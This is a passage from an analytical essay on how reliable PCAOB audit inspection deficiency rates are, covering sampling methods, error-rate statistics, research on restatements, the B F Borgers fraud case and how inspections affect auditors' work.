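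The correction could be large for a real firm. At EY in 2024, 17 of the 48 risk-based selections were deficient, compared with one of the 16 audits that inspectors chose at random or through the target team. If we treat those 16 as a random draw from EY's ordinary clients, the weighted rate is about 12% if a fifth of its clients were high-risk and about 21% if half were. The PCAOB does not publish the real share, so outsiders can't tell which is closer.

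### How much depends on 14 audits

The weighted estimate in the invented example depends heavily on the one deficient audit that inspectors found among the ordinary clients, because it represents 39 others. The estimate would have been 4% if they had found none and 16% if they had found two.

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The method that produces it captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. For one deficient audit in 14, the interval runs from about 1% to 31%. This interval and those below use the Wilson method, which works fairly well with small counts. For the firm as a whole, the interval runs from about 5% to 29%. The weighted estimate of 10% is a better guess than the raw 17%, but its interval is too wide to rule out 17%.

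Inspectors could estimate the deficiency rate more precisely by inspecting more audits of ordinary clients. With the rates in this example, the most precise estimate from 64 inspections would come from about 19 high-risk audits and 45 others. This split would reduce the standard error (the typical size of the error from chance) from 5.5 percentage points to 3.6, but inspectors would expect to find only 7 deficient audits instead of 11.

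A regulator might reasonably prefer to find the extra four. CFO reported that Jeanette Franzel, then a PCAOB board member, described risk-based selection in 2017 as a "remedial approach" meant to push firms to fix known weaknesses. A sample chosen for that purpose is unlikely to measure a firm's overall quality well.

### Looking in more places

Even a perfectly random choice of audits would not settle what share of them are deficient, because the answer depends on how much of each audit inspectors read. Suppose auditors have a 5% chance of doing deficient work in any one area, such as revenue or inventory, and a failure in one area makes a failure in another no more or less likely. The chance that inspectors find no failure in one area is 95%, and in two areas it is 95% of 95%, or about 90%. In general, if each area fails with probability q and inspectors examine k areas, the chance of at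 least one failure is:

1 − (1 − q)^k

If inspectors reviewed three areas per audit instead of two, the measured deficiency rate would rise from 10% to 14%, even though the audits were no worse.

Failures probably tend to occur together, since an overworked team with a careless partner may do poor work on both revenue and inventory. If a tenth of audits have weak teams that fail in 32% of areas, and the other teams fail in 2%, the average is still 5%. At the extreme, a team that fails in one area fails in all of them, and inspectors learn nothing by looking at a second area.

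| Areas examined | Failures independent | A tenth of teams weak | All areas fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 17% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% | 5% |

But a team that spends all its time on revenue may neglect inventory, so audits with one good area are more likely to have a bad one. The deficiency rate would then rise faster than if the areas were independent.

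A firm does not have a single "true" deficiency rate, because the rate depends on how much of each audit is inspected. The share of audits with a deficiency somewhere in the file could be several times the share with a deficiency in the two areas that inspectors read. The weighted estimator gives the rate that inspectors would have found if they had inspected every audit in their usual way, which is useful but is not the share of audits with any deficiency.

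If inspectors reviewed fewer areas per audit in 2025, that could also explain a change in the deficiency rate from the year before. The PCAOB's reports on Deloitte, KPMG and EY list the five areas inspectors reviewed most often at each firm. Across the firms, inspectors reviewed these areas 276 times in 173 audits in 2023, 283 times in 191 audits in 2024 and 296 times in 192 audits in 2025, or about one and a half areas per audit each year.

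The share of these reviews in which inspectors found a deficiency fell from 18% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. The five areas were not always the same, and the counts don't show how thoroughly inspectors read each one. But a cut in the number of areas probably doesn't explain the 2025 results.

### When the inspector is wrong

Inspectors can also misjudge the work they read. The standard way to describe this comes from medical testing. *Prevalence* is the share of audits that really are deficient in the areas examined. *Sensitivity* is the chance that a deficient audit ends up in Part I.A, and *specificity* is the chance that a sound audit stays out of it. The published rate is then:

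observed rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

The first term of the sum is the correct findings, and the second is the mistaken ones. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, 20 of every 100 audits are deficient and only the inspector changes.

| Inspector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct findings per 100 audits | Mistaken findings per 100 audits | Observed rate |
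|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 85% | 88% | 17 | 10 | 27% |
| Moderate | 70% | 95% | 14 | 4 | 18% |
| Lax | 40% | 99% | 8 | 1 | 9% |

The moderate inspector's 18% is close to the true 20% only because his four mistaken findings partly offset the six deficient audits he missed. An observed rate can be about right even when many individual findings are wrong.

A switch from the strict inspector to the lax one would look much like the Big Four's fall from 26% in 2023 to 8% in 2025. Kramer's odds can't rule this out, since they only concern luck. But the PCAOB would have had to go from catching 85% of deficient audits to 40% in two years, and I would expect current or former inspectors to have noticed such a drastic change. A smaller change in strictness combined with some real improvement is easier to believe.

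"Inspector" here means the whole inspection process, including the comment forms and the board's decisions on firms' objections. If the board removes a valid finding, sensitivity falls just as it would if the inspection staff had missed the problem.

Critics have made this argument in both directions. When the rate was rising, Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, asked whether part of the increase came from a change in what the PCAOB decided to include, and warned against lumping major deficiencies together with "foot faults". Kramer suspects the reverse now that the rate has fallen. Both suspicions are hard to test because the PCAOB's reports give neither the sensitivity nor the specificity of its inspections.

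Without those two numbers, the same observed rate can be consistent with very different true deficiency rates. An observed rate of 8% would mean that about 5% of audits were deficient with the moderate inspector, and about 18% with the lax one.

Auditors complain that inspectors fault good work, and the formula limits how often that can happen. If inspectors are at least as likely to fault a deficient audit as a sound one, which seems a safe assumption, the share of sound audits they wrongly fault can't be higher than the observed rate. For the Big Four, that limit was about 8% in 2025, with some sampling error, and 26% in 2023.

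### Comparing firms and years

Deloitte had three deficient audits out of 64 in 2025, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for its true deficiency rate. KPMG had eight out of 64, which gives an interval of about 6% to 23%. If the two firms were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in five. PwC's fall from ten deficient audits in 2024 to six in 2025 is even weaker evidence of a real difference, since chance would produce a change of that size about two times in five. A ranking of the Big Four based on one year's results is therefore weak evidence of which firms audit better.

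Larger differences pass this test. EY's interval was about 19% to 40% in 2024 and about 2% to 13% in 2025. BDO's 34% in 2025 has a wide interval, from about 20% to 53%, but all of it lies above the interval for the Big Four together, which is about 5% to 12%.

These intervals account only for chance, and they are calculated as if the inspected audits were drawn at random from a large population, which they were not. A fair comparison also requires inspectors to choose audits in the same way, review about as much of each one, and apply the same standard. Comparisons between the Big Four in a single year come closest to meeting these conditions. In 2025 inspectors used each selection method equally often at all four firms, and they reviewed the five most common areas a similar number of times at Deloitte, KPMG and EY. The main doubt is whether one firm's risky clients are harder to audit than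 another's.

Comparisons between years are less reliable because inspectors' standards can change, and their methods do change. In 2024 the PCAOB staff began performing certain procedures on every audit they inspected, partly to make the results more comparable. If this added to the checking, it should have raised the 2024 deficiency rate, so the improvement from 2023 may have been slightly bigger than it looked. The proposal to select audits based on firms' own risk assessments would create another break in the series.

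The overall deficiency rate also depends on the share of audits selected at random, and sources disagree about that share. The University of Kansas' *PCAOB risk-based inspection consequences evaluated using new model* (2024) puts it at about 20% up to 2019 and nearly 40% in 2021 and 2022. The PCAOB staff's figures for annually inspected firms never exceeded 21% between 2022 and 2024, and I would trust those more for the years they cover. Doubling the random share from 20% to 40% would lower the overall rate by less than four percentage points, even with the wide gap in deficiency rates that the staff expected between risk-based and random selections in 2024.

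### Random and risk-based results side by side

The PCAOB publishes some comparisons of this kind. Besides the staff's yearly figures, *Inspection Data for U.S. Global Network Firms* charts the deficiency rate by selection method for the six largest firms. *Non-Affiliated Firms Inspection Data* does the same for eight annually inspected firms outside the networks.

The individual reports on Deloitte, EY and KPMG also give how many of the deficient audits inspectors had selected by risk. We can subtract that number from the total to get the rest, though the reports don't separate the random selections from the few made by the target team. These are the combined results for the three firms.

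| Inspection year | Deficient among risk-based selections | Deficient among random and target-team selections |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 of 128 (30%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| 2024 | 38 of 144 (26%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |
| 2025 | 14 of 144 (10%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |

The figures in the two columns fell at different times. Among the random and target-team selections, almost all of the drop came in 2024, before the change of board. Chance alone would produce a drop that large only about once in 90 times. The target team's topics change every year, which could explain a little of the drop. This is some of the better evidence that ordinary audits at these firms actually improved.

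Among the risk-based selections, most of the drop came in 2025, the year in dispute. Auditors may have got better at difficult audits a year after they got better at easier ones. Inspectors may also have become more lenient, which would probably matter most in difficult audits, where more findings depend on judgement. Or inspectors may have picked less risky audits and still called them risk-based. Kramer suggests on CLS Blue Sky Blog that Congress ask the PCAOB whether it meaningfully changed how it selects audits between 2024 and 2025, and the timing of the drop in the table gives Congress more reason to ask.

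None of the 48 random and target-team selections in 2025 was deficient, but the 95% interval for the deficiency rate still goes up to about 7%, so the firms' ordinary audits may not have been flawless.

### An estimate the PCAOB has tried to make

The PCAOB has known for years that its published rates don't measure a firm's true deficiency rate. In 2015 it opened a project to study its results statistically, and its chairman, James Doty, asked whether some random selection would help it judge how pervasive deficiencies were (Whitehouse 2015). The PCAOB speech *Guided by a Mission* proposed combining random selections with what the board had already learned from risk-based ones to reach an overall conclusion about audit quality, which is essentially what the weighted estimator does.

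By 2017, according to Franzel, statisticians had helped the staff develop methods to estimate the overall deficiency rate at individual firms, starting with the largest, and the board had seen preliminary results. She hoped the estimates would also show how well the staff identified risky audits. The PCAOB does not appear to have published any of these firm-wide estimates.

Franzel also thought it would be logical to move to "some other kind of approach" as deficiency rates fell. Rates at the Big Four have now fallen a long way, but risk-based selections still make up three-quarters of the audits inspected there.

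Outsiders could estimate a firm's overall deficiency rate if the PCAOB published a few more numbers. It already offers machine-readable datasets of key information from its reports (PCAOB, 2026). For each firm and year, it could add the number of audits in each risk group, the number inspected from each group under each selection method, and the number of those found deficient. It would also have to explain whether it draws the random selections from all of a firm's audits or only from those left after the risk-based selections. If it draws them from all audits, the deficiency rate among the random selections estimates the firm-wide rate without any weighting.

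To address partial inspection, the PCAOB could publish the number of areas it examined in each audit and the result for each area, which would show how strongly failures cluster. It could do all this without naming companies, though it might have to merge some groups at firms with few clients.

The small number of random selections would still be a problem. To estimate a rate of about 10% to within five percentage points, inspectors need roughly 140 random audits. At 12 a year, that would take more than 11 years for one firm, and by then the early results would be badly out of date. For the Big Four together, it would take about three years.

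## Whether findings match misstatements and other reviewers' judgments

Any estimate of a firm's true deficiency rate depends on how often PCAOB inspectors are right, and nobody has a list of the truly deficient audits to check their findings against. Researchers have instead used rougher tests of whether companies correct their accounts more often after an audit that inspectors faulted, and whether the audit firms' own reviewers find fault with the same kinds of audit.

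### Audits with and without a finding

The PCAOB keeps the names of inspected companies secret, so most researchers cannot match a finding to a particular set of accounts. In the working paper *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia used the board's confidential data to match 3,997 inspected audits, for financial years from 2003 to 2012, with public information about the companies. Inspectors had found that the work did not support the opinion in 27% of the audits.

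| | Audits with a finding | Audits without one |
|---|---|---|
| The company later restated the accounts | 15% | 10% |
| The company reported a very small profit | 17% | 13% |
| The auditor warned that the company might fail | 9% | 5% |

Restatements were more common after the deficient audits, as expected if the findings identify real problems. But 85% of the deficient audits had no restatement. Out of every 1,000 inspected audits, about 40 had both a finding and a restatement, and 73 had a restatement but no finding. Inspectors had found no deficiency in nearly two-thirds of the audits whose accounts were later restated. They may not have been wrong in all those cases, because they reviewed only parts of each audit and the error could have been in a part they didn't review.

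Very small profits are a warning sign because managers facing a small loss have a strong reason to find a little extra income. Aobdia cites a survey of 401 finance chiefs, 40% of whom said they would book revenue this quarter instead of next to avoid missing an earnings target, if the rules allowed either. A good auditor should object when managers go further than the rules allow.

Aobdia found more deficiencies in audits where the auditor gave a "going concern" warning (last row of the table). Researchers had often treated an auditor's willingness to give this warning as a sign of independence and good work, because companies dislike it. Aobdia suggests that auditors feel safer from lawsuits once they have given the warning, and then do less work. He also mentions that failing companies may keep such poor records that they are hard to audit.

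Even taken together, the public measures were poor predictors of what inspectors would find. Given one audit with a finding and one without, a model using only these measures would rate the audit with the finding as riskier about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding facts about the company, such as its size and debt, raised this to 61%.

Inspectors mostly choose risky audits, which could distort all these comparisons. Aobdia tried to correct for this by estimating how likely inspectors were to choose each of 55,736 audits. The correction relied on two types of company that inspectors chose less often for reasons unrelated to risk. His results still held after the correction. However, he could not name the two types without revealing how the PCAOB selects audits, so readers cannot judge whether they were suitable for this correction.

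*Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality* (Aobdia, 2019) used confidential results from PCAOB inspections and from large audit firms' internal inspections, in which a firm's own staff review some of its finished audits. Aobdia tested whether 15 measures that academics use to judge audits from the outside were associated with the deficiencies these inspections found. Three were associated with deficiencies in both sets of inspections: restatements, profits that just reached or passed zero, and audit fees. Seven were associated with deficiencies in only one set, and five with neither.

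### Why restatements are a weak test

A company restates its accounts only if they contain an error, someone discovers it, and the company accepts that it is big enough to correct. Doxey and colleagues found that the material misstatements companies acknowledged had gone uncorrected for about a year and a half on average. Errors that nobody discovered are missing from restatement data, so auditors who missed them can't be told apart from auditors whose clients' accounts had no errors.

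Researchers still rate restatements highly as a measure of audit quality. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2020), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, compared the usual measures with allegations against auditors in 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 shareholder lawsuits. According to Doxey and colleagues, restatements were the best predictor of the enforcement releases. However, the SEC can act only on problems that have come to light, and a restatement is likely to draw its attention, so this result gives limited support for the measure.

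Companies also differ in how likely their accounts are to be wrong before the audit begins, so an excellent auditor may have more restatements than a careless one if its clients keep worse accounts. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* argues that this problem affects nearly every study that uses restatements to measure audit quality. Some researchers have tried to control for it by including whether the company restated its accounts in an earlier period, but the paper uses a simulation to show that this adjustment can itself bias the results significantly.

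The most awkward problem is that an inspection can cause a restatement, because an audit firm that goes back to do the missing work may find an error that would otherwise have stayed hidden. For example, after one of the 29 BDO audits that inspectors reviewed in 2023, the company restated its accounts in connection with the inspection, and BDO revised and reissued its audit report (PCAOB, 2024).

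In an invented example, 8 of every 100 deficient audits leave a material misstatement in the accounts, compared with 4 of every 100 other audits. A quarter of the misstatements in each group are discovered, so 2 in 100 companies restate after a deficient audit and 1 in 100 after other audits. A researcher comparing these rates would correctly conclude that the deficient audits were worse.

Now suppose that 4 in 100 accounts are misstated in each group. People discover a quarter of the misstatements after ordinary audits but half after deficient ones, because the auditor rechecks the accounts after the inspectors' finding. The restatement rates are again 2 in 100 for deficient audits and 1 in 100 for ordinary ones, but this time the deficient audits were no more likely to leave an error in the accounts. A researcher who sees only the restatements can't distinguish the two cases.

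This could matter a lot for Aobdia's comparison. *Do PCAOB Inspection Deficiencies Signal a Firm’s Audit Quality* (Teitelbaum, 2024) reports a count by the Center for Audit Quality, where Teitelbaum works. From 2009 to 2022, inspectors found 1,451 deficient audits at the annually inspected US firms, and 37 inspections led to a "Big R" restatement, in which a company tells investors not to rely on its earlier accounts. Using a commercial database, Doxey and colleagues count 4,412 deficient audits and 233 restatements uncovered through inspections between 2004 and 2021. Inspections therefore led to about three restatements per 100 deficient audits on the first count and about five on the second.

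The gap between Aobdia's 15% and 10% is also five percentage points. If inspections prompted restatements at a similar rate in his sample, they could account for half or even all of the gap. The comparison is rough, because the three datasets cover different years and firms and some of the errors would have surfaced without an inspection. A researcher with access to the confidential data could settle this by excluding restatements prompted by inspections and checking whether a gap remained.

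The result for small profits avoids this problem because the company has normally published its profit before the inspection begins. It is therefore useful evidence that inspectors find fault more often where there is independent reason for suspicion. But the difference between 17% and 13% is modest, and many companies with small profits have done nothing wrong.

For a single audit, a Part I.A finding is good evidence of a gap in the auditor's work but weak evidence of an error in the accounts. An audit committee that learns of a finding on its own company's audit should insist that the auditor do the missing work, but it has little reason to assume that the accounts are wrong.

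### Judging a firm by its inspection report

Investors normally have only the public inspection reports, so they have to judge the audit firm as a whole. Gunny and Zhang (2013), in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, tested whether the reports help investors do this. The results conflicted for firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, and Gunny and Zhang concluded that these firms' reports did not distinguish better auditing from worse during the period inspected.

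Gunny and Zhang judged audits by restatements, going-concern opinions and abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash, such as a sale to a customer who will pay next month. Abnormal accruals are those that a statistical model cannot explain by ordinary features of the business, such as growing sales. They can be a sign that managers have exaggerated the figures, but they can also mean that the model does not suit the company.

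The going-concern measure of audit quality now looks doubtful, since Aobdia found that audits with these warnings were more likely to be deficient. Gunny and Zhang warn that the reports on firms inspected every three years do not capture the going-concern aspect of audit quality. If Aobdia is right, that failure may be due more to the measure than to the reports.

The reports might also provide little information about a large firm for a simpler reason. Inspectors read parts of about 60 audits at each of the Big Four, while a study of the firm's clients covers hundreds or thousands of companies whose audits nobody inspected. Every large firm also has some deficient audits in most years, so researchers are comparing firms whose numbers of findings differ only somewhat. Aobdia could compare individual audits, which gave him a much better chance of detecting a link.

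### Would another reviewer agree?

A firm's internal inspectors seem well placed to provide a second opinion because they know its methods and can read the whole file, although they also work for the firm. JD Supra's *Common PCAOB Inspection Findings* includes cases in which PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies that a firm's own monitoring had missed when it reviewed the same areas. These cases show that the two kinds of reviewer can disagree about the same work, but not how often they do.

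Internal inspection results may also overstate the overall quality of a firm's audits. Aobdia and Petacchi found in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* that auditors at large firms can often predict which audits their colleagues will inspect. They put extra effort into those audits, which makes a good rating more likely. An internal inspector may therefore be right that the audits he saw were good, even if the firm's other audits are worse.

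PCAOB inspections seem harder to predict than firms' internal inspections. Aobdia's working paper cites a survey by Houston and Stefaniak of 107 partners at large audit firms, who said they could not tell in advance which of their audits the board would choose, or in which year. If the PCAOB found more deficiencies than a firm's internal inspectors did, part of the difference could be that auditors had prepared for the internal inspection but not for the PCAOB's, even if both groups of inspectors applied the same standard.

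Aobdia's 2019 results suggest that the two groups overlap in what they consider a bad audit. A measure can narrowly pass a statistical test in one dataset and narrowly fail it in another, especially if one is smaller, so the seven measures that matched only one group aren't necessarily seven disagreements. But the study compares each group with outside measures of quality, so it doesn't show how often the two would reach the same verdict on an audit.

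These studies also don't test whether two PCAOB teams would agree about the same audit. That is a serious gap, because experienced auditors and inspectors can interpret the same evidence differently. Aobdia cites research putting inspectors' average time in practice at 12 years, and they usually spend about a week on site with each audit team. Even so, two teams could disagree about whether a sample of 25 invoices was big enough.

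The PCAOB could measure how often inspectors agree by giving some files to two teams, neither of which knew the other's conclusion. It would have to allow for agreement by chance. If two teams each faulted 27% of audits at random, they would agree about 61% of the time, mostly by both passing the same audit. At the Big Four's 2025 deficiency rate of 8%, they would agree by chance 85% of the time.

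A standard correction is a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two inspectors each found deficiencies in 27% of audits and agreed on 80 audits out of 100, kappa would be about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance agreement and perfect agreement. The PCAOB would need to run the test on difficult audits as well as easy ones, since two competent inspectors will rarely disagree about an auditor who did nothing.

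### The case of B F Borgers

B F Borgers was an audit firm near Denver whose work almost every outside reviewer considered terrible. This makes it a useful test of whether a very bad inspection record can identify a very bad firm.

| Inspection year | Audits reviewed | Audits with Part I.A deficiencies | Public company clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 8 | 80 |
| 2020 | Not inspected | – | – |
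| 2021 | 10 | 10 | 168 |
| 2022 | 11 | 11 | More than 170 |

The figures for 2019 and 2021 come from the PCAOB's *2021 Inspection B F Borgers CPA PC* (2022), and those for 2022 from Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers*.

These were basic failures rather than disagreements over judgments such as discount rates. At one technology company, the auditors tested revenue only by comparing it with the previous year's figure and checking some of it against the company's own information system. At an industrial company, the auditors did a significant amount of their work after issuing the audit report. One partner was responsible for 147 audits in a single year.

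An audit firm must also have a second experienced auditor, the engagement quality reviewer, check the important judgments before it issues its report. Two people did about 96% of these reviews for Borgers's public company audits, and the PCAOB doubted that either was competent to do them. In all ten audits that inspectors reviewed in 2021, the quality reviewer had missed a deficiency in an area that the audit team had marked as a significant risk. The firm's quality reviewers all signed off through one shared account under the initials "DA". The partners running the audits could use it too, so a partner could have recorded a second auditor's approval of his own work.

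Yet the PCAOB put none of the ten audits in its "incorrect opinion" class. Inspectors found errors in some of the accounts, including a wrong exchange rate and a missing disclosure about transactions with related parties, but the inspection had not led to any restatements. Counting the restatements arising from that inspection would therefore have revealed no problems with Borgers's audits.

On 3 May 2024 the SEC (2024) charged the firm and its owner, Benjamin Borgers, with fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC's order, staff had copied old workpapers, changed the dates and passed them off as the current year's work, and the files described planning meetings that never took place. The firm had 369 clients whose filings between January 2021 and June 2023 relied on its work, and in at least 75% of those filings the work did not meet PCAOB standards. Borgers and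 his firm agreed to pay $14 million and accepted permanent bans from practising before the SEC, without admitting or denying the findings.

Over three inspections, inspectors judged 29 of 30 audits deficient, and the SEC's investigation supports their findings. The SEC's figure of 75% is not directly comparable, because it is a minimum and also covers reviews of quarterly accounts, but both figures indicate that most of the firm's work was deficient. The SEC also had far more evidence about how the files were made. An inspector reading one year's workpapers might not notice that they were the previous year's with new dates.

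More than four years passed between the first of these inspections and the ban, and the firm more than doubled its client list in that time. It took on so many new clients in 2021 that it dominated that year's rankings, according to Accounting Today's *SEC shuts down auditor BF Borgers*. By the end it had the eighth-largest client list of any US audit firm but only 50 staff, 10 of them certified public accountants, the NZ Herald reported. Its clients included Trump Media & Technology Group, Donald Trump's social media company.

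Slow publication was part of the problem. The PCAOB's report on the 2021 inspection is dated 22 December 2022, when most of the accounts concerned were about two years old. A 12-month confidentiality period kept the board's criticisms of the firm's quality control, including those about the partner with 147 audits, from the public until at least the end of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting* argues that such delays make inspection reports and disciplinary orders less relevant.

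Faster reports might not have been enough to alert clients. A client could not have concluded from the deficiency rate alone that Borgers was faking its files, because very high rates are common at small firms inspected for the first time, and presumably most of those firms are not frauds. Heavy workloads were not unique to Borgers either. At Marcum, a larger firm, one partner had 75 public company clients and one quality reviewer had 118, according to Bloomberg Law. Some companies may also have wanted an auditor who asked few questions.

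The ban forced many of these companies to find another auditor quickly. *SEC Charges Now-Suspended Audit Firm BF Borgers* (2024), a client note from the law firm Debevoise, explained that a company needed a new auditor if any filing from 3 May onwards would include figures that Borgers had audited or reviewed. This created an unusual opportunity for research, because if the new auditors rechecked the old figures, the number of misstatements they found would help to show how much damage almost worthless audits do.

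In this case, inspections were a useful warning about the firm as a whole. Borgers's clients should have been worried when repeated inspections found the same kinds of failure, even though none of the ten audits led to a restatement. Inspection results are much less useful for choosing between firms with similar records, such as the Big Four. Gunny and Zhang's results are consistent with this.

### Rising deficiencies and falling restatements

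Across the profession, inspection deficiencies and restatements have recently moved in opposite directions. The PCAOB's overall deficiency rate rose from 29% in 2020 to 46% in 2023. Doxey and colleagues found that the share of audited accounts that companies later withdrew through a Big R restatement fell from about 8.5% for 2005 to under 5% by 2007, and to between 1% and 2% in the last years they studied, which end with 2022. Weighted by company size, the recent figure is below 0.5%.

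The researchers conclude that audit quality has reached historically high levels. They note that even if the true number of misstatements were double the known number, the rate of wrong opinions would stay below the 5% rule of thumb in most years. They also found that share-price losses when companies announced restatements came to about 2.5 basis points of the market's value a year, or $2.50 for every $10,000 invested. One of the four researchers holds a professorship funded by EY, though they declare no competing interests.

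The total number of restatements also fell, from 858 in 2013 to 402 in 2022, according to Teitelbaum. This makes it less likely that Big R restatements declined merely because companies became less willing to use that label for the same errors.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is due to auditors. Published accounts are the joint work of a company and its auditor, and companies have had to take their internal controls more seriously since Sarbanes-Oxley. If company accountants made half as many errors, restatements could fall even while auditors became more careless. Restatement figures also exclude errors that auditors persuade clients to correct before publication.

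The assumption that hidden errors are no more numerous than known ones is also a guess. Doxey and colleagues support it partly with a study of SEC comment letters, in which the agency's staff question a company about its filings. Only 211 restatements seemed related to letters covering 6,702 company-years, about 3%. This is reasonable evidence that the staff's questions seldom expose a serious error. But companies answer these letters themselves, and managers who have hidden a fraud will try to hide it from the SEC too.

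Teitelbaum claims that the inspection process has confirmed the largest firms' audit opinions 99% of the time, based on 37 restatements among 4,668 inspected audits. The 99% is the share of inspections that did not end in a Big R restatement, so it counts every audit with an undetected error as confirmed. Inspectors do not confirm that accounts are right.

Deficiencies rose by more than half in three years, with no sign of a comparable rise in known misstatements, although some of the latest accounts may still be restated. Critics of the profession would therefore be wrong to cite the 46% deficiency rate as proof that nearly half of company accounts are unreliable. By the same reasoning, the fall to 23% in 2025 is very little evidence that accounts have become more accurate.

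## How inspection changes auditors' work, and how firms have gamed it

PCAOB inspections could make audits better even if the findings are a poor guide to whether a company's accounts are right. Auditors who expect someone to read their files have a reason to work more carefully. This effect is difficult to test in the US, where the PCAOB inspects every firm that regularly audits public companies, so there is no comparable group of uninspected firms.

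### Auditors the PCAOB could not reach

Foreign auditors provide a better comparison. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect every firm that audits an SEC-registered company, wherever the firm is based, but some governments prohibit inspections of their auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not, and found higher audit quality where it had access. His evidence included auditors' going-concern warnings and their reports of internal control weaknesses.

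The main threat to this conclusion is that governments did not decide at random whether to let inspectors in. Suppose auditors report control weaknesses at 6% of companies in a country that admits inspectors and at 3% in a country that bars them. Inspections may have made auditors in the first country more willing to report bad news. But companies there may have worse controls, or the courts may be quicker to punish an auditor who stays silent.

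Lamoreaux found the same pattern in countries with and without a local audit regulator. This makes it less likely that auditors open to inspection did better only because a local regulator already supervised them. The countries may still differ in other ways, and he describes the result as an association. Going-concern warnings are also an imperfect measure of audit quality, since Aobdia found that American audits with these warnings were more likely to be deficient. The practical size of the improvement is hard to judge because more warnings and reported weaknesses can't be converted into a number of errors avoided.

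Inspections abroad also seem to affect audits that the PCAOB has no power to inspect. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) studied companies from 55 countries that had no US listing but used an auditor registered with the PCAOB. Audit quality at these companies improved after the PCAOB first inspected their auditors, beyond any effect of the auditors knowing that an inspection might come.

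A firm that only wanted to impress inspectors would have had no reason to do better work for these clients. More likely, it changed its training or methods in ways that affected all its audits. Firms might have been improving anyway, but then firms in many different countries would have had to improve around the time of their first inspections.

### Inspectors' criticism of control audits

In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, DeFond and Lennox (2015) compared US audit firms that inspectors criticised heavily with firms they criticised less. They used difference-in-differences, which here means comparing how each group's audits of companies' internal controls changed over time.

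In an invented example, inspectors find many deficiencies in firm A's control audits and few in firm B's. Firm A then issues adverse opinions on controls to 7% of its clients, up from 4%, while firm B's share rises from 4% to 5%. Something that affected both firms, such as a new accounting rule, could explain one percentage point of firm A's increase. The method attributes the other two points to the inspections.

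DeFond and Lennox found that auditors issued more adverse opinions when inspectors had reported higher deficiency rates. They also found that the extra adverse opinions went to companies that deserved them, which suggests that auditors were doing better work and not just issuing more adverse opinions to be safe. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with auditors doing more work.

DeFond and Lennox found that these audits improved, and their 2017 journal article discussed why inspections might have failed to improve them. Inspectors do not choose audits at random, so the faults they find may be unusual, and fixing them might do little for a firm's other clients. Fixing them also costs money. Clients are more likely to dismiss an auditor that charges higher fees or issues an adverse opinion, so a firm has a commercial reason to do as little as possible.

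The comparison would be misleading if a firm's clients had changed along with its inspection results. A firm that took on many badly run companies would give inspectors more to criticise, and its auditors would also find more weak controls to report. Both numbers would rise even if inspection had no effect on the auditors' work. The higher fees don't rule this out, because badly run companies also cost more to audit.

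### What happens after a finding, and after a pass

*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia, 2018) looked at individual audits to see how engagement teams react when inspectors criticise their work, which studies of whole firms can't show. When inspectors had put an audit in the part of the report on unsupported opinions, then called Part I, the firm put more effort into that client's later audits.

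This is weak evidence on its own. Inspectors look for troubled clients, which tend to need more audit work every year. A team that cut corners in one busy year might also have gone back to its normal hours without any criticism.

The effects on other clients are more convincing. According to Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, auditors also worked more hours on uninspected audits if the same partner or office had received a finding on a different audit. One client's problems wouldn't normally create extra work on another's accounts, so the most likely explanation is that the partner or office took the criticism seriously and applied it to other audits.

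When inspectors reviewed an audit and issued no finding, however, audit quality fell the next year and audit hours fell two years later. Aobdia suggests that auditors relax because the PCAOB is less likely to pick the same client again so soon. They may also conclude that they had been doing more than inspectors require. Aobdia writes in the abstract that firms and clients in several cases "gravitate toward the level set by the Part I Finding bar".

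This matters because most inspected audits pass. Suppose auditors add 10% to their hours after a finding and cut them by 3% after a pass. At the 2025 deficiency rate of 23%, the increases and cuts would almost exactly cancel out across the inspected audits. At the Big Four's 8%, total hours would fall by about 2%. The 10% and 3% are invented, and the example leaves out the extra work on other clients and the effort auditors make because they expect an inspection. But it shows how inspections could do less to increase auditors' effort as results improve.

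A graded result like the UK's might help, because a team that narrowly passed would know that it had and would be less likely to relax. The PCAOB could also inspect some clients' audits again soon after a clean inspection, so that a team that passed could not assume its next audit would go uninspected.

### Whether clients care

Audit firms would have a stronger reason to improve if they lost clients over bad inspection reports. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research, including a 2010 study by Lennox and Pittman and another by Johnson, Keune and Winchel, that found little sign of American companies leaving their auditors for this reason.

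Aobdia, however, found that a company was more likely to change auditors after inspectors faulted its own audit. The two results are compatible. Most clients learn almost nothing about their own audits from the public reports, which don't name the inspected companies, but a company may hear about a finding directly from its auditor. The auditor will probably also do more work and may charge more for it, so some companies may leave because of the bill rather than the finding.

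According to Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*, Aobdia and Shroff asked whether outsiders value an audit more when the PCAOB oversees the auditor, and whether this affects the auditor's market share. *Do U.S. Investors Value Foreign Component Auditors?* cites their 2017 results as evidence that PCAOB inspections of foreign auditors make investors more confident in companies' accounts.

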